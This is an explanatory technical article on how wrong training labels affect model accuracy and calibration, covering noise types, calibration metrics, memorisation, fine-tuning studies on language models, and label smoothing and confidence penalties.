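# Training on unreliable labels: how it makes models overconfident, and the regularisation methods proposed against it

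## What an unreliable label is, and how a model's confidence is judged

In machine learning, a model learns from examples paired with target answers, called labels. The label for a film review might be "positive", for a news story its topic, and for a mathematics problem its answer. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers call wrong labels label noise, and the share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate. Ordinary training has no independent way to tell which labels are wrong, so it fits the model to them just as it does to the right ones. This can make the model give more wrong answers or make it too confident in the answers it gives. The two problems often occur together, but a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

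### Where the labels come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on labels at several stages. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web. The label is whatever token the writer put there, and usually nobody checks it. If a page gives the wrong year for a battle, the wrong year is the label. Even text with many editors has this problem. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there.

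Later stages use labels that people write on purpose. Companies and researchers pay annotators to sort texts, write good answers or pick the better of two answers. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons why even experts make mistakes: fatigue, inattention, insufficient guidelines and questions with no objective answer. Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online by the task, cost less than experts but have less knowledge, and some now use language models to do the work.

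Other models also supply labels directly. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes two widely used collections of example conversations, Tulu and SmolTalk, which contain answers generated by language models. A model makes different mistakes from a tired person. Human annotators fill gaps in their written instructions with training, discussion and convention, whereas a model relies much more directly on the text, according to *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026). A gap in the instructions can therefore lead a model to repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

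The last source of unreliable labels is an answer key that contains errors. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a verifier (a program or another model) decides which ones to reward, usually by comparing them with a key. For MedCalc, a set of medical calculation questions, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Some relied on information wrongly extracted from the patient's case, and others on a score added up by the wrong rule. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven reviews they made, which is encouraging but a very small check.

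### Random, class-dependent and systematic errors

Random noise does not depend on what the example contains. An annotator produces it by clicking through a batch of news stories without reading them, so that a football report is as likely to be labelled "business" as "technology". Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) create it artificially in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* With k classes and a noise rate of ε, each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and moves to each of the other classes with probability ε/(k − 1). With four classes and a noise rate of 40%, a label has a 13.3% chance of moving to each wrong class.

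Class-dependent noise is less even. Annotators who do read the stories will rarely mistake sport for anything else, but they may often mix up business and technology. A transition matrix records this as a table of flip probabilities. The numbers here are invented:

| True class | Label "sport" | Label "business" | Label "technology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Business | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
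| Technology | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j, so each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate is (0.02 + 0.17 + 0.20)/3 = 0.13. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) uses this layout. Some papers, including *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), swap the rows and columns, so a formula copied from one paper into another can give wrong results without an obvious error.

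The matrix rests on the assumption that once the true class is known, nothing else about the text affects the chance of an error. Systematic errors violate this assumption. Zhu and colleagues worked with Hausa and Yorùbá news datasets labelled by rules instead of readers, in which 50% and 33% of the training labels were wrong. The rule for the topic "Africa" used a list of African countries and their capitals. A story about a trade dispute that mentions Nairobi in passing would match such a rule. Because the mistake recurs on a recognisable kind of text, a model can learn it as if it were part of the task.

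Human annotators also make systematic errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' toxicity labels correlated with markers of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators marked a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so the labelling was partly at fault.

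Some evidence suggests that the kind of label error matters more than the amount. When Zhu and colleagues replaced 70% of the labels in an English news dataset at random, BERT (a language model from 2018) lost only about 10% in accuracy. In a Hausa dataset, rule-based errors in half the labels led to a 35% loss. The comparison isn't clean, since the English set had 108,000 training texts and the Hausa set about 2,000, but it is a reason for caution about methods tested only on random label flips. Li and Zhu (2024) observe in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* that random flips remain the standard test because they are easy to generate, even though they model real errors poorly.

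### How common wrong labels are

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports the best-known figures for label errors. In the test sets of ten popular datasets, an algorithm called confident learning flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example (or, in the two largest datasets, each of a sample of them), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers endorsed it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It was 2.90% for the IMDB film reviews, 3.90% for Amazon reviews and 1.09% for a collection of newsgroup posts.

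That figure is a minimum, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm passed over. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) suggests how many errors it could have missed. Seven annotators spent about two years reviewing this collection of scanned documents, and on 11.8% of the test pages they found a wrong label or one they were unsure of. Confident learning estimated 2.0 to 6.0% on the same pages and caught at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. The algorithm's model had been trained on the labels it was used to check, so it had learned many of the errors.

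Nahum and colleagues avoided that circularity by using language models that had not trained on the labels. They drew 160 examples from each of four datasets in which the label marks whether a text is consistent with its source. When the models disagreed with a label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the models' answer. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong. For example, "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled "inconsistent", although the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

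Most audits examine test sets, but the figures that exist for training data vary too widely for a single noise rate to mean much. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives an error rate of 1.20% for the word labels in CoNLL-2003 (training portion included), a standard collection for finding names in news text. Li and Zhu cite an estimate of 38.5% for Clothing1M, a million training images whose labels came from keywords in the surrounding web text. Careful people can also make many errors when the task is hard. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two datasets that pair English sentences with formal logic.

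### What training does with a label

For each example, a classifier outputs a probability for every possible label. The cross-entropy loss looks only at the probability p(y | x) that the model gives to the label y in the training data for the input x, and charges the negative logarithm of it. Over N examples the loss is the average:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the right topic of a news story and 0.01 to the topic that a careless annotator chose. The cross-entropy loss is 4.6, about ninety times the 0.05 it would have been with the correct label. Training can lower the loss on this story only by raising the probability of the wrong topic. Language models use the same loss, with the next token as the label.

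*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that cross-entropy loss is, on average, lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the labels. When the labels are noisy, these are the frequencies of the noisy labels. With a finite training set, a large model can also fit individual labels, which is memorisation.

### Accuracy, calibration and selective answering

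Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration concerns the probabilities attached to them: among all answers to which the model gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than that frequency. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

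ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 out of 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. Accuracy in that group is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. The model gives the other 40 answers a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

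In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes this with two quantities, coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate among those answered). With a threshold of 0.8, the model above answers 60 questions with a risk of 25%, compared with 31% if it answers every question.

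Changing every 0.9 to 0.75 reduces the ECE to zero, but a suitable threshold still accepts exactly the same answers because their order has not changed. The ECE is also zero if the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.69, its overall accuracy, but selective answering then becomes impossible because no threshold can separate the answers. AUROC, a common measure of the ordering, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.58 for the original model and 0.5, which is chance level, for the model that always reports 0.69.

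These conflicts occur in trained models. Guo and colleagues watched an image classifier's test error fall from 29% to 27% late in training while its probabilities got worse. Later designs partly avoided this, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found image models that were both accurate and well calibrated. The conflict with selective answering is more severe. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers on softened labels. These classifiers made slightly fewer errors when they answered everything, but they could answer almost nothing when at most 1% of their accepted answers were allowed to be wrong.

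### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

The obvious measure of a classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. A language model's confidence can be measured in at least three ways: by taking the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by asking the model to state how sure it is. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the research along these lines and warns that consistent answers need not be correct. A model that has thoroughly learned an error can give the same wrong answer every time.

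The three measures of a model's confidence can differ widely. Across the small models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the token probabilities for the same questions. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. When the same models could pass on a question, with a penalty of two points for a wrong answer, they passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher.

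Ghosh and colleagues also compared the signals on 842 questions after calibration. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.037) than agreement among ten answers (0.070), but it achieved this by staying close to the average accuracy, much like the model with the constant 0.69. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

One weakness of token probabilities is that they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text. After a bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, and in most settings it was lower than accuracy. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was 0.732, and higher than accuracy in all 20 settings. So the same model can look underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on the prompt. A claim that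 a training method reduces overconfidence needs to include how confidence was measured.

### Regularisation

Regularisation is any constraint or added loss term that keeps a model from fitting its training labels too closely. The classic form adds a penalty to the cross-entropy, with a number λ that sets its strength:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of the model's parameters, which discourages large values. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the point where accuracy was highest.

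The methods against label noise share a more specific idea, which is to trust each label less than fully. Many of them amount to training on a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × given label + α × something else

Some methods train the model on a mixture of the label and a second distribution, which has weight α. The second distribution may be an even spread over all classes or the model's own current prediction. Say a review is labelled "negative", the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and α is 0.2. Mixing in the model's prediction makes the target 0.82 for "negative" and 0.18 for "positive", so the label still dominates, but the model is no longer trained to push its probability for "positive" to zero. Using the same α for every example also reduces the weight of correct labels, which are usually the majority. A method can avoid this only if it can tell which labels are suspect, which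 is hardest for systematic errors because a model can learn them as readily as the task itself. Other methods leave the label unchanged and modify the loss, for instance with an estimated transition matrix.

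## How wrong labels make a model inaccurate and overconfident

Wrong labels can raise or lower a model's confidence. Random label noise makes a model less confident than it should be when training data are plentiful. Systematic errors make it confident in wrong answers. When data are limited, a large model can also memorise individual training labels, which raises its confidence whether or not the labels are right. A trained model usually shows a mixture of these effects, but they are worth separating because a method that simply lowers confidence helps against memorisation and worsens the effect of random noise.

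### Random errors make a model underconfident

Take a film-review task with two classes in which annotators flip 20% of the labels at random, and a kind of review that is truly positive with a probability of 0.95. Such a review can get the label "positive" in two ways. Either it is positive and the annotator labelled it correctly, or it is negative and the annotator flipped the label. The total probability is

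0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies, so with unlimited data the model learns a probability of 0.77. It still answers "positive" and is right 95% of the time, but its confidence is 18 percentage points too low.

Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give the general rule. With k classes and a noise rate of ε, a true probability p turns into

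q = (1 − εk/(k − 1)) × p + ε/(k − 1)

Every class's probability shrinks by the same factor and then gains the same amount, so the most probable class stays the most probable as long as the noise rate ε is below (k − 1)/k, which is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. With four classes and a noise rate of 40%, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.58, but the other three classes average only 0.14 each, so the model's answer doesn't change. The noise rate can vary between examples, provided it stays below the limit for every example and an error is equally likely to land on any wrong class.

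Olmin and Lindsten illustrate the rule with a small network that separates points arranged in circles. With 20% of its training labels flipped, it reached an accuracy of 0.984 on clean test data, compared with 0.992 for a network trained on correct labels. The network trained on flipped labels also gave visibly less certain probabilities, a change that accuracy does not measure.

Class-dependent noise is a little more harmful, because it can change the model's answer when two classes are almost equally likely. In the previous section's invented table of flip probabilities for news topics, annotators mistake technology for business more often (0.19) than business for technology (0.15). Suppose a story has a 0.52 probability of being about technology and a 0.48 probability of being about business. Its label will be "business" with probability 0.50 and "technology" with probability 0.49, so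 the model that best fits the labels will predict business, the less likely topic. The same noise would not change the prediction for a story with a 0.95 probability of being about technology.

The underconfidence is easy to miss if the test labels contain the same errors. The model with a confidence of 0.77 agrees with 77% of the noisy test labels, so its measured ECE (expected calibration error) is zero. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a correction for random noise that estimates the true accuracy in each group of answers from the accuracy measured on noisy labels. In the two-class example this gives (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.95. The correction needs only the average noise rate in each group, and estimating that is much easier than identifying the wrong labels. *LWCal* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, found that standard methods for adjusting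 a model's confidence after training can also become unreliable when the labels they use are corrupted.

### Systematic errors make a model confidently wrong

Suppose a labelling rule gives the topic "Africa" to 90% of the trade stories that mention an African capital, when a careful reader would call them "business". The other 10% get the right label. If the model puts a probability of q on "Africa" for these stories and the rest on "business", its average loss on them is

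−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where it is 0.33. A model that put 0.95 on the correct topic would have an average loss of 2.70, about eight times as high. More data from the same rule doesn't help, because it only makes it more certain that the model will give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9.

A model like this is calibrated to the labels but not to the truth. On these stories it answers "Africa" every time with a confidence of 0.9, which matches 90% of the labels but is never right. Averaging over the whole test set can hide much of this error. Suppose these stories make up a tenth of the test set, and on the rest the model is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.95. Measured against the truth, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which doesn't look alarming. But if the system answers whenever its confidence is above 0.8, it gives every one of these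 wrong answers.

This kind of harm depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones on some type of example that the model can recognise, so the overall noise rate is a poor guide to it. In the example, only about 9% of the labels are wrong if the rest of the data is clean. The same share of random errors would not change any of the best model's answers.

### How a model memorises its labels

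The calculations so far assume unlimited data, which would let the model train on many similar examples and learn how often each label occurs among them. Real training sets are finite, and training often passes over the same examples several times.

A classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient describes how the loss changes as a score rises, and training moves each score in the opposite direction. For cross-entropy the gradient is simple, as Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, use in their analysis. For class i it is

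pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the class, and yᵢ is 1 for the class in the label and 0 for all others. Take the news story from the previous section, where the model gives 0.95 to the right topic and 0.01 to the topic in the label. The gradient is 0.95 for the right topic and −0.99 for the labelled one, so training pushes the first score down and the second up.

On a single example, the gradient is zero only when the model gives the label a probability of exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires the label's score to exceed the other by 4.6, 0.999 requires a gap of 6.9, and 0.9999 requires 9.2. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, so unless something else limits the scores, continued training keeps widening it, whether the label is right or wrong.

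This is consistent with the earlier result that the model learns 0.77. If thousands of similar reviews carry conflicting labels and the model must give them all the same prediction, their gradients cancel out at 0.77 and the prediction stops changing. The model can move past 0.77 only if it can tell the reviews apart and give each one its own prediction.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily large networks fit wrong labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Several networks still reached 100% training accuracy, or very close to it, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. Their accuracy on new images was about 10%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes,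 a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any adjustment to the training settings. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Ordinary regularisation didn't reliably prevent this. With weight decay, some of the networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, though AlexNet, an older design, did not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation can improve results on new data but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. Networks that can memorise any labels also do well on new examples after fitting correct labels almost perfectly. Theorists are still trying to explain why, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the problem.

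### Correct patterns first, wrong labels later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found evidence that networks do not simply memorise real data, even though they can memorise random data. They trained a small network 100 times, each time from different random settings and for a single pass over the data. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, which suggests that some examples fit shared patterns better than others. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Enlarging the dataset also slowed fitting far more on random data than on real data. A network can apply a pattern it has found to new examples, but it has to learn random examples separately.

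They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They were also more optimistic about regularisation than Zhang and colleagues. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could be tuned to make noise harder to fit without hurting performance on real data.

Liu and colleagues observed the two phases by training a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images. Later, its predictions on those images changed to match the wrong labels.

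Suppose 100 reviews are all positive, but 40 of them are labelled "negative". At the start of training, the model gives each review a probability of 0.5 of being positive. In the gradient, the 60 correct labels push that probability up with a combined strength of 60 × 0.5 = 30, and the 40 wrong ones push it down with 40 × 0.5 = 20. The upward push is stronger, so the model learns to recognise positive reviews.

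When the probability reaches 0.6, the correct and wrong labels have equal and opposite total gradients (60 × 0.4 = 24 and 40 × 0.6 = 24). A model that could use only what the reviews have in common would stop here, classifying every review correctly with a confidence of only 0.6. A larger model can also use details of a particular review, such as an unusual name. Each wrong label now has a larger gradient than each correct one (0.6 compared with 0.4), and the model can use these details to fit the wrong labels. Over time the probability moves towards 1 for the 60 correctly labelled reviews and towards 0 for the 40 wrongly labelled ones.

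Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence also occurs in a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, so it is not limited to deep networks. Their proof covers a quite specific case, two clusters of points with almost as many dimensions as examples. The correctly labelled majority determines the early direction of training, and the remaining dimensions then give the classifier enough freedom to memorise every wrong label.

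Confidence therefore depends on when training stops. *ProSelfLC* (2022) reports that networks' confidence is far below their accuracy before they begin to fit the noise, and that the gap is larger with 40% random noise than with 20%. This fits the example above, where the model is entirely accurate at a confidence of 0.6. Early stopping, which halts training before memorisation starts, can preserve accuracy but leave the model markedly underconfident. If training continues, the model can end up overconfident instead.

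None of this protects much against systematic errors. A rule that puts every story mentioning Nairobi under "Africa" is a simple pattern, so a network may well learn it early, along with the correct patterns.

### Overconfidence when the labels are correct

A model can be overconfident even if nobody has added wrong labels to its training data. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small image network from 1998, with a much deeper modern network on photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. When they varied the number of layers and their width separately, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose with both. Batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

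Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to raise its confidence in answers it already gives. A larger network can push the training loss lower, so it ends up more confident. On new examples some of its answers are wrong, but its confidence is nearly as high as it was in training. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality, and size alone doesn't determine calibration, since some later designs were both accurate and well calibrated, as the previous section noted.

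A model doesn't have to be large to be overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, a simple method for two-class problems that computes a weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into a probability. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the data follow a logistic model, examples far outnumber parameters, and every label is drawn with its true probability. The fitted model is still overconfident whenever it predicts a probability above 0.5. In simulations with 100 inputs and 2,000 examples, it was overconfident at every level of confidence.

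The model is overconfident because its fitted weights reflect accidents of the sample as well as the real relationship. Suppose it predicts 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.2, and a tenth of that score comes from such accidents. The remaining score of 1.98 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. Bai and colleagues show that, when examples are plentiful, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves the overconfidence, and for a small model with ample data it hardly matters.

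Models are not always overconfident. The result assumes no regularisation, and penalising large weights generally reduces the error. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different function for turning scores into probabilities that makes the model underconfident over part of the range. Still, these results mean that overconfidence alone is not evidence of wrong labels.

Instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model trains on example requests and answers, can also worsen calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found significantly worse calibration after this stage in several open models, even without added label noise. They link the severity of the problem to the size of a model's internal representations and vocabulary.

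### What wrong labels do to language models

Most language models now learn a specific task by fine-tuning, which is further training of a model already trained on a large amount of text. The BERT experiments in the previous section suggest that this earlier training helps against random label errors, but much less against rule-based ones.

Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to how BERT fits the two kinds of error. They stopped training when accuracy on held-out noisy labels was highest, then tested whether a high loss could identify the wrong training labels. For random noise, the AUROC was above 0.90, so the model had learned most of the correct labels and few of the wrong ones. For the rule-based errors in Hausa and Yorùbá, the AUROC was much lower, and BERT had fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates. They suggest that errors tied to the content of a text may be easier to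 fit. That would make sense if wrong rules are among the simple patterns that a model learns early.

They also tried four established methods for handling noisy labels. Gains over ordinary training with early stopping were below 4% under random noise and at most about 1.5% under rule-based errors, and some methods did worse. A later study, *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), excluded random noise on the grounds that BERT's robustness to it was already established.

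That robustness has limits. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model to judge reviews of restaurants and other businesses, to find answers in a passage, and to translate from English to French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. In some runs they corrupted the label, for instance by swapping "positive" and "negative" or by substituting an answer from another question. In others they kept the label and added typing or grammar errors to the input. Each test set had 1,000 uncorrupted examples.

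The scores below are percentages of correct answers for sentiment and F1 scores for question answering. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
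| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Wrong labels did much more harm than errors in the input, which did little and sometimes left scores slightly higher. With 40% of its labels flipped, Qwen2 lost almost 37 points on sentiment, which left it not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Translation suffered less in the two larger models. Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 52.0 to 50.4.

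Flipping 40% of the labels in a two-class task leaves the correct label with a frequency of at most 0.6. With random flips and unlimited data, this shouldn't change any of a model's answers, but the margin is small and the models had only 10,000 sentiment examples to learn from. The flips also weren't always random. The 75.5% figure for GPT-2 came from flipping labels selected for their influence on training, while random flips gave 82.3%.

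Llama-2's scores did not fall steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. On sentiment it did better with 30% wrong labels than with 20% or none, and on questions it did far worse with 30% than with 40%. In three more sentiment runs with 40% of labels flipped, differing only in the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is well below guessing, perhaps because a generated answer counts only if it matches the label. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 1.1% on the same test. Since accuracy varied by nearly 70 points between seeds, a difference between two single runs means very little at this noise rate, and the same probably applies to Qwen2's large drop.

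The fine-tuning method made little difference in the one case the study checked, GPT-2 with 40% wrong labels. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, reached 73.9%, and full fine-tuning reached 75.5%. Earlier work cited in the study had found that LoRA resists label noise better than full fine-tuning.

### Calibration after training on wrong labels

Like Zhu and colleagues, the fine-tuning study measured accuracy but not calibration. Olmin and Lindsten complained in 2021 that research on label noise consistently overlooked the quality of a model's probabilities. There are still few studies that measure it after fine-tuning a text model on wrong labels.

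In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) study a model called Laya. It reads a message and a question with a fixed set of options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives a probability for each option. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled, and tested it on 1,065 more from the same source. In some runs they replaced labels with another option at random. In one run they replaced 20% of the labels with the option that models trained on the clean data most often confused with the right one.

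| Training labels | Change in accuracy (points) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – (accuracy 86.9%) | +6.6 |
| 10% random errors | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% random errors | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% random errors | −8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20% errors towards the most confusable option | −7.4 | −7.2 |

Laya was overconfident after training on clean labels and underconfident after every noisy run. With 10% random errors, accuracy did not detectably change, but average confidence fell from above accuracy to below it. The shift is close to what the formula for random noise gives. With 20% errors and three options, average confidence should fall from 93.5% to about 75%, and the measured value comes to roughly 71%.

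The result has some weaknesses. Each noisy condition is a single run on synthetic data. Laya's training also ends by rescaling its confidence to fit a held-back part of the training set. In the noisy runs, that part contained wrong labels too, so some of the underconfidence may come from the rescaling. Training lasted only four passes over the data, which gave the model limited opportunity to memorise.

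Confusable errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. Khan and Misri note that this difference may be somewhat overstated, because they used the test examples to work out which options were confusable. Average confidence was almost the same in both runs (about 72% and 71%), so the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller with confusable errors only because more of the answers were wrong, not because the model was better calibrated. The experiment did not include a labeller who is wrong most of the time on some recognisable kind of message, which is where confident mistakes should be worst.

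## Softening the labels: label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in the given label. Label smoothing prevents this by spreading a small share of each label's probability equally over all possible answers. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for image recognition in 2016, and it is now so common there that, as Xia and colleagues note, researchers sometimes use it without mentioning it in their papers. Smoothing generally lowers a model's confidence, but its effect on accuracy and on how useful the confidence is depends on the kind of label error and on how people use the confidence.

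### How smoothing caps confidence

With K possible answers and a smoothing rate of α, the target for each answer is

target = (1 − α) × given label + α/K

where the given label is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the others. With four answers and a rate of 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the labelled answer and 0.025 for each of the other three. The gradient from the previous section, probability minus target, is now zero when the model's probabilities match these numbers. That happens when the labelled answer's score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.925/0.025) = ln 37, or about 3.6. If the model goes further and reaches a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.99 − 0.925 = 0.065, and training pushes the score back down. With an ordinary label the gradient would be −0.01, and the score would keep rising.

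Label smoothing only slightly weakens the effect of a wrong label at first. For the mislabelled news story in the previous section, ordinary training pushes the wrong topic's score up with a strength of 0.99, and smoothed training with a strength of 0.915. The main difference is that a model that memorises the story eventually stops at a probability of 0.925 for the wrong topic instead of approaching 1, so it still gives the wrong answer, but less confidently.

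Smoothing also fits the general form of regularisation, a loss plus a penalty. Apart from a constant, training on smoothed labels minimises

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × D(u‖p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the answers, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K answers probability 1/K. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. D(u‖p) is the sum of (1/K) × log((1/K)/pᵢ) over all the answers.

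### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the label alone and charged the model for being certain. They measured certainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when the model puts everything on one answer and highest when it spreads its probability evenly. The loss for an example with label y is

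−log p(y | x) − β × H(p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because D(p‖u) equals log K − H(p), this is the same as adding β × D(p‖u) and dropping a constant. The two methods therefore differ in the direction of the divergence: smoothing uses D(u‖p), and the confidence penalty uses D(p‖u).

On a single example, both methods stop the model at a finite score gap. With four answers, a confidence penalty with a β of about 0.3 and label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 both stop when the label's probability reaches 0.925. But the two methods treat very unlikely answers differently. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, for which a good network might assign 10⁻³ to "Audi" and 10⁻⁹ to "carrot". Smoothing pushes both up towards α/K, since D(u‖p) grows without limit as any answer's probability approaches zero. Entropy multiplies each logarithm by the answer's own probability,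 so "carrot" contributes almost nothing and the penalty mostly leaves its probability unchanged.

The two divergences also grow by different amounts as a model becomes more certain. Suppose the top probability among four answers rises from 0.97 to 0.9997 and the other three share the rest equally. D(u‖p) rises from 2.08 to 5.52, while D(p‖u) rises only from 1.22 to 1.38 and cannot exceed ln 4, about 1.39.

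In Pereyra and colleagues' experiments, the confidence penalty improved next-word prediction in news text more than label smoothing did. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 78.4 for the baseline, 76.6 with smoothing and 74.7 with the penalty. In speech recognition, smoothing did slightly better, cutting the error rate from 23.2% to 21.6%, compared with 22.0% for the penalty. In English-to-German translation, neither method clearly improved a model that already used dropout.

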